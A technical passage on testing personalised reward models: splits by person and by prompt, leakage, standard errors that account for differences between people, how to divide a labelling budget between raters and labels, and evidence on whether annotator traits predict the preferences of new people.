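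Varoquaux's rule suits reward models, since a chatbot has both returning and new users and its developers need a score for each group. The low score that Little worried about is the correct one for Eli, because the model will have no labels from him. Little's argument does imply a small correction, since a team that measures 66% after training on 800 people may train its final model on all 1,000, and that model should do slightly better with new people. The example about age is harder to answer, because the 200 held-out people come from the same pool and share whatever is unusual about it.

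If every patient has just one record, the two splits are identical. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a preference benchmark, likewise has only one query per user, so any split of it is a split by person. It therefore can't be used to measure seen accuracy, which is needed to calculate a participation gap.

### New people and new prompts

Eli may ask about wine stains, which the raters have already judged, or about something that isn't in the training data. A fuller test therefore holds out prompts as well as people.

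Suppose the team with 50,000 labels picks 20% of its people and, independently, 20% of its prompts. It trains only on labels that involve neither. If everyone labelled a similar mix of prompts, the labels divide like this:

| | Prompts in the training data | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 32,000 labels, for training | 8,000 labels |
| New people | 8,000 labels | 2,000 labels |

To get a test score for the top left cell, the team also has to hold back a few thousand of those 32,000 labels. It can then compare all four groups. Suppose accuracy on familiar prompts is 74% for the raters and 71% for new people, and accuracy on new prompts is 72% for the raters and 66% for new people. The participation gap is then 3 points on familiar prompts and 6 points on new ones.

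A difference like this would make sense. The model can handle a familiar prompt by repeating the choice that most raters made, which will also suit most new people, but on a new prompt it has to apply what it has learned about taste in general. If the team had tested new people only on familiar prompts, it would have found half the gap that new people will see in ordinary use, where most prompts are also new.

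*PersRM-R1* (2025) tests its model in the bottom right cell. The model judges whether a text matches a particular person's writing style, and no author appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The test also covers kinds of writing absent from training, such as blog articles and chat logs. This is a demanding test, but without scores for the other cells, it can't separate the effect of new authors from the effect of new kinds of writing.

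The grid's drawback is that it leaves few labels in the bottom right cell. In the example, that cell holds only 4% of the labels, or ten for each of the 200 new people.

### Leaks between training and test

Information about the test labels can reach the model even if no label appears in both sets, most simply through a shared prompt. MultiPref, for example, has four labels on every comparison. If a team splits such data by label, Ana's, Bo's and Cem's votes on the wine question may be in the training set while Dita's is in the test set. The model has then trained on the same pair of answers three times. To get a score on new prompts, the team has to keep all labels on a prompt on the same side of the split.

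Rankings cause a similar problem. Suppose a rater ranks answer A above B and B above C, and a random split puts those two comparisons in the training set. The third, A against C, then follows from them. Splitting a conversation can leak even more. If a chat continues from the reply the person chose, the text of the second turn reveals the first choice. Each ranking and each conversation should therefore stay whole on one side of the split.

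A test score can also depend on which language models wrote the responses. A reward model may learn that raters like one chatbot's style, which doesn't help when a different chatbot writes the answers. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each person's few labels with a large pool of unlabelled responses. In one experiment with simulated users, the pool raised accuracy by 3.2 points when its responses came from the same six language models as the labelled ones, but by only 0.7 points when they came from two other models. Holding out all the responses of one language model would show how much a test score depends on having trained on responses from the same models.

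A user-aware model must not be tested on the same labels used to adapt it to a new person. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, the model represented a new person's taste with 32 personal weights, fitted to 30 labels. With more weights than labels, some set of weights can almost always reproduce every choice. If the person had chosen by flipping a coin, the fitted model would still score 100% on those 30 comparisons, but about 50% on the next ones. Barreto's team avoided this problem by measuring accuracy on a separate test set. Ideally, a person's adaptation and test labels should also involve different prompts.

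Developers can also gradually leak information about the held-out people into the model. Each time they keep a new setting because it raised accuracy on those people, the model becomes a little better suited to them. Saeb's team called this reuse of test data the most important problem with subject-wise testing. Yuan's team did it to some extent, since it chose learning rates by the sum of seen and unseen accuracy. The remedy is to hold out another group of people for choosing settings and to use the test group only once.

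A team that starts from an existing reward model, as Xu's team did with the open model Skywork-Reward-V2, also has to check whether that model's training data includes labels from the people held out later. If it does, those people are not new to the model.

### How certain a score for new people is

Suppose a team tests its model on 20 new people with 1,000 test labels each and gets an average accuracy of 66%. Ordinary software treats all 20,000 labels as independent draws, so it would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.34 / 20{,}000}$, or 0.3 percentage points, which makes the result look very precise.

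But the labels are not independent, because some people are easier to predict than others. If the 20 happen to include several people like Dita, all of their labels pull the average down together. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between people, $N$ the number of people, $m$ the number of labels from each, and $a$ one person's true accuracy. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{N} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[a(1-a)]}{Nm}}$$

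If accuracy varies between people by 5.6 points, the first term is 0.000157 and the second is 0.000011. The standard error is then about 1.3 points, four times the software's figure, and the 95% interval is about 63% to 69% instead of 65.3% to 66.7%.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, which depends on the number of people but not the number of labels. A million labels from each of the 20 people would only reduce the standard error from 1.30 to 1.25 points. Spreading the same 20,000 labels over 200 people would reduce it to 0.5.

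The team doesn't need to know $\tau$. It can compute one accuracy for each person, take the standard deviation of those 20 numbers and divide it by $\sqrt{20}$. It can also use the bootstrap, which recomputes the average many times on random resamples of the data. The resampling must draw whole people, each with all their labels, because drawing single labels would give the figure of 0.3 again.

The same method gives a standard error for the participation gap. In the example with 1,000 raters, if true accuracy varies by 5.6 points in both groups, the standard error is 0.5 points for seen accuracy and 0.6 points for unseen accuracy. The groups contain different people, so the squared standard errors add, and the 6-point gap has a standard error of 0.8 points.

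This calculation treats the trained model as fixed. A different 800 raters would have produced a somewhat different model, so it helps to repeat the split with other people held out, as OpenAI did with its five groups of labelers. Varoquaux recommends repeating the split many times, with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set each time, and advises against testing on one case at a time.

Yuan's team also recommends reporting the spread across people, and not just the average. On handwritten digits, accuracy at the 5th percentile was 100% for writers who had taken part in training and 91.7% for new writers, although the averages differed by only 0.7 points. (A score of 91.7% is what 11 correct digits out of 12 would give, so this tail may consist of single mistakes.)

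Percentiles are comparable only if people in both groups have similar numbers of test labels, which Yuan's team made sure of. They aren't comparable in the example with 1,000 raters, where each rater has 10 test labels and each new person has 50. Even if true accuracy varied by 5.6 points in both groups, measured accuracy would vary by about 15 points among raters and 9 points among new people.

Published error bars often show how much a score changes when a team repeats its experiment. Barreto's team gives 99% intervals over five runs, and Xu and colleagues give the standard deviation over five random seeds. These figures are useful for comparing methods, but they can understate how much a score would change with other people. Xu's team tested on real preferences from 20 known and 20 new users for Reddit summaries and 19 of each for Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots,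 and running more seeds would not add people to either group.

On Chatbot Arena, Xu's team also scored the ready-made Skywork model without fitting it to either group of users. It got 80.3% for the "seen" users and 76.9% for the "unseen" ones, a gap of 3.4 points that had nothing to do with who took part in the team's training. Chance could easily produce a gap that large, because the 38 users had about 15 test comparisons each, and the standard error of the difference for a single division into two groups of 19 is about 3.4 points. The team's own method got 83.0% for seen users and 81.0% for unseen ones. That smaller gap of 2 points is no evidence that the method does worse with new people.

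## Deciding how many raters to recruit and how many labels to ask of each

A team with a budget for 40,000 labels could hire 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, for 1,000 labels each. It could also hire 4,000 raters for ten labels each, or 40,000 for one label each. All three plans produce the same amount of training data, but they differ greatly in how much the team can learn from it about new people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that quantifies this difference, and by that bound the third plan is best. The bound is correct, but a team with only one label from each rater couldn't train a user-aware model.

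### How the number of raters limits the estimate

Let $m$ be the number of raters and $n$ the number of labels from each. (In the standard-error formula of the previous section, $m$ was the number of labels per person.) For a model $c$ that the team fixes before collecting the labels, $L_S(c)$ is the average loss on those $mn$ labels. $L_{\mathcal{D}}(c)$ is the expected loss over the whole population, which is the inter-user loss from earlier. According to Proposition 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

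$$\big|L_{\mathcal{D}}(c)-L_S(c)\big| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{v_w}{n}+v_b\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$\delta$ is the risk of error that the team accepts. At 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $g$ is 3.69. The within-rater variance $v_w$ measures how much one person's loss varies across comparisons, averaged over people. The between-rater variance $v_b$ measures how much average loss varies across people. Barreto's team caps the loss at a high value and divides it by the cap to keep it between 0 and 1.

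The derivation takes four steps:

1. Average the $n$ losses of each rater. Ana's labels all reflect Ana's taste, so they are not independent draws from the population. The $m$ averages are independent, provided the team picks its raters at random, and each has the expected value $L_{\mathcal{D}}(c)$.
2. Apply Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far the mean of $m$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. If $v$ is the variance of one rater's average, the chance of an error larger than $\epsilon$ is at most $2\exp\!\big(-m\epsilon^2/(2v+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon)\big)$.
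3. Split the variance into $v = v_w/n + v_b$. Averaging over more labels smooths out the variation within one rater's labels, but it leaves the differences between raters untouched.
4. Set the chance of error equal to $\delta$ and take logarithms. This gives the quadratic equation $m\epsilon^2-\tfrac{2}{3}g\epsilon-2gv=0$, whose positive solution is the bound.

Suppose $v_w$ is 0.04 and $v_b$ is 0.01. The table shows the bound at 95% confidence for each of the three plans, along with two standard errors that the next part explains.

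| Raters | Labels from each | Bound on the error in the loss | Standard error for the population | Standard error for these raters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.0158 | 0.0010 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 0.0054 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 0.0031 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |

With 40 raters, $v$ is 0.01004, of which 0.01 comes from differences between people. Unlimited labels from the same 40 people would lower the bound by less than 0.0001. If a quarter of the population likes short answers, we would expect ten such people among 40 raters, but we might by chance recruit only six. More labels would measure those six people's tastes more precisely, but there would still be too few of them. Adding raters shrinks both parts of the variance, so the bound approaches zero as $m$ grows, even if each rater gives only one label.

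These figures are bounds on the error in an estimated loss. A bound of 0.0054 means that the model's average loss on the labels is within 0.0054 of its loss on the population, but the model could still often be wrong. The scale also depends on the cap. If the cap is 5, we multiply by 5 to get back to the loss used in earlier sections, which gives a bound of 0.42 for 40 raters and 0.027 for 4,000. A coin-flip prediction has a loss of 0.69, so an error of 0.42 could hide most of the difference between a good model and a useless one.

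Bernstein's inequality gives a conservative bound, especially when $m$ is small. An ordinary 95% interval for the 40 raters would be about ±0.031. But the standard errors lead to much the same conclusion as the bound. The 40,000 labels from 40 people give about as precise an estimate as 200 labels from 200 different people, and the same number from 4,000 people give about as precise an estimate as 14,300 labels from 14,300 different people.

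### Are the raters a sample or the whole population?

The last two columns of the table reflect a choice in statistics between treating raters as *fixed effects*, when the aim is to learn only about those people, and treating them as *random effects*, when they are regarded as a sample from a larger population.

A company that builds an assistant for its own 40 employees, all of whom supply labels, can treat them as fixed. Differences between the employees add no uncertainty because nobody is missing from the sample. The standard error is 0.001 however the company divides the 40,000 labels among them. If the company uses the same labels to draw conclusions about the public, including Eli, the standard error is about 16 times as large.

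Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) describe a similar division in machine learning in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*. In *multitask learning*, the learner has to do well on a fixed list of tasks. In *metalearning*, the tasks are drawn at random from a population, and the learner has to find something that will help with tasks it hasn't seen. They suggest thinking of each task as a person, so intra-user generalisation resembles multitask learning and inter-user generalisation resembles metalearning.

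A fixed-effects model has separate weights for Ana, Bo, Cem and Dita, but none for Eli. A random-effects model also estimates the average and spread of such weights across people. The average gives a starting point for Eli's weights, and the spread determines how far a few labels from him should move them.

To estimate that spread, a team needs at least two labels from some of its raters. With only one label from each rater, it can measure the total variance of 0.05 but can't separate it into $v_w$ and $v_b$. A small pilot, with perhaps 200 people and 20 labels from each, would provide the estimates needed to plan the main collection.

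### When training chooses the model

Proposition 1 applies to a model that the team fixed in advance. Training searches through many models for the one that fits the labels best, and the winner may owe some of its low loss to luck. Proposition 2 allows for this. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of models that training can choose from, $\tilde{c}$ the one with the lowest loss on the labels, and $c^*$ the one with the lowest loss on the population. Then, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

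$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(\tilde{c}) \le L_{\mathcal{D}}(c^*) + 2\inf_{\alpha}\big[\epsilon_\alpha+2\alpha\big]$$

The term $\epsilon_\alpha$ is the bound from Proposition 1 with two changes. It uses the variances of the model whose loss varies most, and it replaces $g$ with $g_\alpha=\ln(2|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ counts the distinct models, treating two as the same if their losses are never more than $\alpha$ apart. The infimum is taken over $\alpha$ to give the smallest total. The factor of 2 is needed because the chosen model's loss may be underestimated while the best model's loss is overestimated.

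If $\mathcal{C}$ contains exactly a million models, we can set $\alpha$ to zero, and $g$ then rises from 3.7 to 17.5. With the same variances as before, the second term is 0.64 for 40 raters with 1,000 labels each, 0.025 for 4,000 raters with ten each, and 0.014 for 40,000 raters with one each. The loss ranges from 0 to 1, so the possible excess loss of 0.64 with 40 raters is too large for the bound to be a useful guarantee.

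The proposition also shows when a user-aware model is worth having. User-aware models include the user-blind ones, since a model can ignore who is asking. Moving to the larger set can therefore lower the best possible loss, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(c^*)$, but it also raises $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$. If everybody agrees, the best user-aware model ignores the user, so the larger set increases the error term without lowering the best possible loss.

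In the population from earlier, where people choose the long answer with probability 0.9 or 0.1, knowing each person's taste lowers the best possible loss by 0.286, or 0.057 after dividing by a cap of 5. Suppose the team can choose from 1,000 user-blind models or a million user-aware ones. If each rater gives ten labels, choosing from the larger set adds 0.006 to the error term with 4,000 raters, much less than the 0.057 gain, but 0.23 with 40 raters, much more than the gain. These figures compare guarantees, so a user-aware model trained on 40 raters might still do better in practice.

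Disagreement also matters because the between-rater variance, $v_b$, depends on the model as well as the people. On the wine question, a user-blind model that predicts 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.44 on someone like Ana and 1.12 on someone like Dita. A perfect user-aware model has a loss of about 0.33 on both, so the between-rater variance disappears. Barreto and colleagues point out that this can partly offset the disadvantage of a larger set of models.

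A set of models can also be too large for any guarantee. If a model may make unrelated predictions for every person, the logarithm of $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ grows in proportion to the size of the population. With a million users and a thousand raters, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The bound should fail here, because such a model could fit every rater without learning anything that applied to Eli. Shared features rule out most of these models in advance.

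Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, reports mixed experimental evidence on how often personalising a model improves it. Some studies found that personalised models did better, while others found that ordinary models often matched or beat them.

### Why one label per rater is too few

For a fixed number of labels, the bound in Proposition 1 is smallest when each rater gives only one ($n = 1$). Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting as many raters as there are labels, though they acknowledge that this won't always be feasible. This design has a more basic problem for a model that adapts to people.

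A rater ID that appears only once carries no information unless it comes with something else, such as the person's age. If every rater gives one label and nothing else is known about them, the labels show only what share of people choose each response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such data can't distinguish lasting disagreement between people from wavering by individuals, just as a user-blind score of 0.7 couldn't.

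Asking the same people twice distinguishes the population with settled tastes from one in which everyone chooses the long answer seven times in ten. Two different people disagree 42% of the time in both populations, but the same person changes their answer 18% of the time in the settled population and 42% of the time in the other. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the choices are coded as +1 and −1, the variance of people's average answers is twice the difference between the rate at which two people disagree and the rate at which one person changes their answer. This variance is 0.48 for the settled population. If a team already knew the overall split well, it could estimate the variance with a standard error of about 0.04 by asking 400 people twice.

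Most raters don't need to answer anything twice. For those who do, the two answers have to be independent. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make tastes look more settled than they are. A delay helps, like the three days between the two rounds in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting some raters decline to choose, because a forced choice can make indifference look like disagreement.

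Learning the shared features also takes more than one label per person. Suppose a model has a single feature, and each person always chooses the response with more of it or always chooses the one with less. Ana's first label, for the long wine answer, fits any candidate feature. She may like length, or she may like the brand names in that answer. If she next chooses a long answer without brand names over a short one with them, length explains both choices and brand names don't. One label each from any number of people could not have shown this, because each person's single choice would fit either feature.

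Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove a general version for classifiers that add up $k$ shared features and compare the total with a threshold. Without further assumptions about the data, a learner can learn nothing about the features from $k+1$ labels per person, however many people there are. It can learn them from $k+2$ labels per person, given enough people. Comparisons need no threshold, which is why two labels were enough for one feature in the example. The result for $k+2$ assumes that each person labels consistently, and the number of people needed can grow exponentially with $k$. Far fewer people are needed when each gives a number of labels roughly proportional to $k$.

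Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, found a similar limit for a model in which people prefer whichever item is closer to their ideal. If the items have $d$ dimensions and each user makes far fewer than $d$ comparisons, even infinitely many users generally reveal nothing about their shared distance measure. But if the items have a simpler structure, each user can help to determine part of that measure.

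These results are consistent with Proposition 1 because that bound concerns how well a team can measure a model's loss when the model already has a prediction for everybody. A model with personal weights has no prediction for Eli until he supplies an adaptation set. Barreto and colleagues therefore treat adaptation as part of the model, so every person, rater or not, first supplies labels for fitting the weights. If that takes 30 labels, a plan for "one label per rater" requires 31 labels from each rater.

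### When the strength of a preference matters

Single labels also can't show which answer has the higher average score, which matters even to a team that only wants one default answer for everyone. Suppose three-quarters of people choose the long wine answer 70% of the time, and the rest choose it 1% of the time. The long answer gets 52.75% of the votes. In Bradley-Terry scores, the first group prefers the long answer by 0.85 and the second group prefers the short answer by 4.6, so the short answer is ahead by 0.51 on average. If everyone instead chose the long answer 52.75% of the time, the votes would look the same, but the long answer would be ahead on average.

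*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that with one comparison per user, no method can avoid such errors in every population. It also shows that a second comparison per user doesn't remove the problem for standard RLHF, which pools all labels and ignores who gave them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that pairing each label with another from the same user can partly correct the training objective.

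*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed for a full solution grows with $\log(1/\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to detect. The obvious method, which estimates each user's preference separately and then averages, can need a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ because its estimates are biased.

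One of their better methods replaces each person's count of wins, $w$ out of $d$ repeats, with $H_w-H_{d-w}$, where $H_w=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1w$ and $H_0=0$. The expected value of this difference approaches the person's true score gap as $d$ grows. In the wine example, the average of these estimates still favors the long answer after six repeats per person but correctly favors the short one from the seventh repeat on.

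Nobody will answer the wine question seven times without being influenced by their earlier answers, so this describes what the data would have to contain more than how to collect it. Real datasets fall well short. Aiyer and Shao note that an early release from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user, and those votes weren't repeats of the same comparison. The limitation doesn't affect a team that only wants to predict choices with a user-blind model, since such a model needs only the vote share.

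### Counting the cost of each person

Recruiting a rater costs money before the first label arrives. Let $f$ be the fixed cost of a rater, measured in labels. It includes recruitment and training, as well as any labels that go into fitting personal weights. A budget worth $K$ labels then pays for $m=K/(f+n)$ raters, and the variance of the estimated loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{v_w}{n}+v_b\right)=\frac{f+n}{K}\left(\frac{v_w}{n}+v_b\right), \qquad \text{which is smallest at}\quad n=\sqrt{f\,\frac{v_w}{v_b}}$$

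Survey planners use the same rule to decide how many households to visit in each village. If $f$ is zero, the rule gives the smallest possible $n$, which matches the advice to collect one label per rater. When people differ more, $v_b$ is larger and the team should ask each rater for fewer labels.

Suppose recruiting and training a rater costs as much as 70 labels, fitting the personal weights takes 30 labels, and adaptation leaves the two variances from before unchanged. Then $f$ is 100 and the best $n$ is 20. Each rater gives 50 labels, including the 30 for fitting their weights, and costs as much as 120, so a budget worth 40,000 labels pays for 333 raters. The bound from Proposition 1, applied to the loss after adaptation, is 0.020. With $n=1$, the same budget would pay for 396 raters, but the bound would be 0.034. The exact choice of $n$ isn't critical, since the bound stays between 0.020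 and 0.022 for any $n$ from 10 to 40.

Like the original advice, this calculation minimises an upper bound, which is a weakness because a different bound can have its minimum somewhere else. In their theory of federated learning, Wang and colleagues prove a bound for training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Their bound is the sum of two terms. The one for new people shrinks with the square root of the number of people, and the one for new data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per person.

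If both terms had the same constant, the best way to divide 40,000 labels would be 200 people with 200 labels each. One label per person would be among the worst plans, because the second term would not shrink at all. For some training methods, the team proves sharper bounds in which the second term also shrinks with more people. In both theories, more labels can't make up for having too few people, but neither theory gives a reliable figure for the best number of labels.

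An experiment could find that figure by holding the total number of labels fixed and varying the number of people who supply them. Most published experiments on this question change both. Barreto's team found that accuracy on new simulated users rose with the number of raters, but the team also lengthened training in proportion. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports steady gains from more training data, but the numbers of users and response pairs increased together. It also notes that a model with more shared features needs more labels from each user.

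*P-GenRM* (2026) varied the number of labels per person. With one preference pair per user, its personalised reward model was 59.8% accurate on data from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose to 64.6% with two pairs and 72.7% with three, and was 72.5% with four. The theory of shared features suggests that a model with dozens of features would need far more than three labels per person, but that theory covers learning from scratch in the worst case, whereas this model started as a language model already trained on a great deal of text about what people like. The levelling off after three pairs comes from a single dataset, with margins of error of about two points.

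Who the raters are also matters. All the bounds assume the team draws raters at random from the target population, so 40,000 workers from one website would mainly give a precise estimate for that website's workers. Kang's theorems add a condition on variety, which is that the raters' personal weights together cover every direction in the shared features that could change which response is best for someone. If the raters meet this condition, a simple learner's total shortfall from the best responses stays bounded however long it runs; otherwise the shortfall keeps growing, at least logarithmically.

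Kang proves this for a fixed list of users, so the proof applies directly to raters and only by extension to Eli. The extension seems reasonable because if none of 4,000 raters cares about brand names, hiring another 4,000 with the same tastes won't give the model that feature.

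## Predicting a new person before they have given any labels

A reward model can predict the preferences of someone who has labelled nothing by using its raters' choices and whatever the developer knows about the person, such as their age or country. There is an exact limit to how well a model can predict from the raters' choices alone. Researchers disagree about how far traits like age and country can raise that limit, partly because many published tests of traits used people whose labels had helped train the model.

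### The best score without personal information

Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer the other. Barreto and colleagues use this case to show how little a developer can do without knowing who is asking. The developer can always give the more popular answer, which disappoints the same 49% of people every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which disappoints everyone about half the time. The second policy gives people the answer they prefer slightly less often (0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% for the first), though it may seem fairer.

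The guessing game from the first section gives the general rule. As before, $p_H$ is a person's probability of choosing the first response and $\bar p$ is the average over the population. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(p_H,\,1-p_H)\big] \;\ge\; \max(\bar p,\,1-\bar p)$$

The left side is the success rate of a player who learns who the judge is before picking a response. The right side is the best success rate a player can achieve without knowing. Knowing the judge can't hurt, because the player can ignore that information and pick the popular response, and it helps only when the judge prefers the other one. If the first response is the more popular one, the gain is $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,1-2p_H)]$, so only people with $p_H$ below one half contribute. Dita chooses the long wine answer with probability 0.1, so she contributes 0.8. Ana, Bo and Cem contribute nothing, so the average gain over the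 four raters is 0.2, the same 20 points as before. The gain would be the same if one of those three only slightly preferred the long answer.

A test score averages over many comparisons. Suppose a test has five, on which 51%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% of people favor the leading answer. A user-blind model can't do better than pick the leading answer every time, so its expected accuracy on individuals can't exceed the mean of the five shares, 71.2%. If everyone were perfectly consistent, a model that knew each person's taste would score 100%, so 28.8 points depend on personal information. (People's own inconsistency lowers that upper limit in practice, as a later section explains.)

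The ceiling is easy to overestimate. Suppose three people label each of the five comparisons, and the team uses the share who chose the majority answer as its estimate of how popular that answer is. Three labels split either three to none or two to one, so the estimate cannot fall below two-thirds, even when people are divided 51 to 49. On average, the estimated ceiling would be about 82%, almost 11 points too high. The team would do better to find the leading answer from some people's labels and measure its popularity from other people's. That estimate is slightly low if the first group is small, because a small group sometimes favors the less popular answer.

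A developer who knows people's ages can pick the popular answer within each age group. This raises the ceiling on accuracy only if most people in some group prefer a different answer from the rest. Suppose a quarter of the population is over 60, and 55% of them prefer the long wine answer, compared with 75% of younger people. A survey would easily detect the age difference, but the model should still pick the long answer for everybody, so its accuracy stays at 70%, the share of the whole population who prefer that answer. If the shares were 40% of older people and 80% of younger people, the overall figure would again be 70%, but the model should now pick the short answer for older people. Its accuracy would rise to 75%, so even a 40-point difference between the groups adds only 5 points.

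### Traits and IDs as predictors for new annotators

The simplest way to use traits is to describe the person in a language model's prompt and ask how they would respond. The evidence that this works is poor. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title, and *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes can lower agreement with people. But a model might do better if it learned from data how traits relate to judgments.

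In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by combining five datasets in which annotators rated texts and gave their age, gender, race and education. The combined data has 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on 21,632 texts.

| Task | What annotators rated | Scale | Annotators in training | New annotators in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy | Tweets | 1 to 5 | 182 | 53 |
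| Offensiveness | Reddit comments | 1 to 5 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness | Emails | 1 to 5 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety | Conversations with a chatbot | Yes, unsure, no | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment | Tweets | 1 to 5 | 1,036 | 297 |

The last two columns are for a split by annotator, in which nobody in the test set appears in training. The team used another group of annotators to choose settings. They also split the data by text, so that the test set had new texts labeled by annotators who also appeared in training.

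The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, to predict the rating a particular annotator gave a text. They replaced its usual output with a scoring layer like those in reward models. Each version received the text alone, the text with the four traits, the text with the annotator's ID number, or the text with both. The team trained each version with 30 random seeds and compared them by macro-averaged F1, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

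On the split by text, adding traits improved the predictions on all five tasks, and adding the ID improved them much more. Adding traits to the ID made no substantial difference. On the split by annotator, the gains from traits, IDs or both were negligible. (The paper plots these scores as bars without printing their values.) An ID shouldn't help with a new person, because the model has never seen that ID, but traits should have helped if the model had learned how older and younger people differ.

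To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues went back to the split by text and compared two groups of annotators. People in the first group each had a combination of traits that nobody else in the test set shared, such as a Pacific Islander man in his late forties with no education beyond high school. People in the second had one of the most common combinations. In the sentiment data, for example, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education. Adding traits greatly improved predictions for people with unique combinations but did not consistently improve them for people with common ones.

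This suggests that the model was using traits to identify individual raters. For example, it could associate "aged 71" with Dita's particular taste, which would help predict her next comparison but not necessarily Eli's.

Another possible explanation the team mentions is that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly. The split by annotator can't rule this out, because the training data may include nobody who shares a new person's rare profile. The study covers only four traits and annotators in the United States. Its error bars show only the variation between training runs, and the safety test had only 25 new annotators.

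Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, had found a similar pattern without using traits. They gave each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns from that person's labels. The table shows BERT's accuracy on their five datasets with more than 50 annotators.

| Task | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with embedding | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with embedding |
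|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1% | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| Emotions | 63.0% | 70.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| How committed a speaker is to a claim | 40.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 40.3% |
| Sentiment | 47.1% | 60.2% | 43.9% | 40.8% |

The embeddings helped on every task with known annotators but on none with new annotators, whose embeddings contain nothing learned from them. Deng's team calls the loss on new annotators minimal, which is accurate for four of the five tasks. On sentiment, however, the embeddings produced a 13-point gain for known annotators and a 3-point loss for new ones, so a developer who saw only the gain would wrongly expect an improvement for new people.

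Models of known individuals can still help predict how a new group will be divided. Tavernor, El-Tawil and Mower Provost (2024), in *The Whole Is Bigger Than the Sum of Its Parts*, trained a model to predict how each of 1,434 annotators would rate the emotion in recorded speech. They pooled these predictions to estimate the spread of ratings in three other datasets, without any information about who had labelled them. On all three, the pooled estimates were closer to the real spread than those of a model trained on the spread directly. Their predictions of the average rating were less consistent, and worse than the other model's on some datasets. A good estimate of the spread gives a better probability for someone like Eli, but doesn't show which side he is on.

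### Evidence that traits help

Several studies have found larger benefits from traits. *Jury Learning* (2022) used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A model that saw only the text was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding traits such as race, gender and political affiliation reduced the error to 0.81, and also adding the annotator's ID reduced it to 0.61. The text-only model's error was larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for white annotators (0.87).

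*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used the same collection and added a short survey about the annotators' online habits and opinions. The prediction error was 0.88 with text alone, 0.79 with traits, and 0.69 with traits and survey answers. ID numbers raised it to 0.92, perhaps because a language model makes better use of a description than of an arbitrary number.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier studies used too few annotator traits at once. They combined seven or eight, including education and political views, and trained the model to give similar representations to annotators who agreed. The model's F1 score on toxic comments was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for the better of two models without traits. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

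None of these studies reports a separate score for new people. *Jury Learning* held out comments, while Fleisig and colleagues divided their data by example and don't describe holding out any annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin count 2,316 annotators in the hate speech data, all but one of whom were in the training set. In the toxicity data, 891 of the 2,656 test annotators were new, so a separate score for them would be informative. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a test meant to cover "unfamiliar annotators", but it also splits the data by text, and some annotators appear in both the training and test sets.

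The more detailed a profile is, the fewer people share it, and the more easily it can act as a disguised ID. In Fleisig's data, fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of traits and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator. A model trained on such profiles can learn about individuals without learning anything about groups.

One of Fleisig's results is harder to explain this way. A model given only an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with the full set of traits. The groups formed by these answers had 31 members on average, with a standard deviation of 142, so a few groups were very large and the average annotator shared all three answers with several hundred others. These answers can't have identified most people individually, so the model had probably learned some real group differences. The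 size of the effect is uncertain, though. Adding gender alone raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, but a well-trained model would ignore a useless trait. Differences of about 0.1 may therefore partly reflect how well each training run went.

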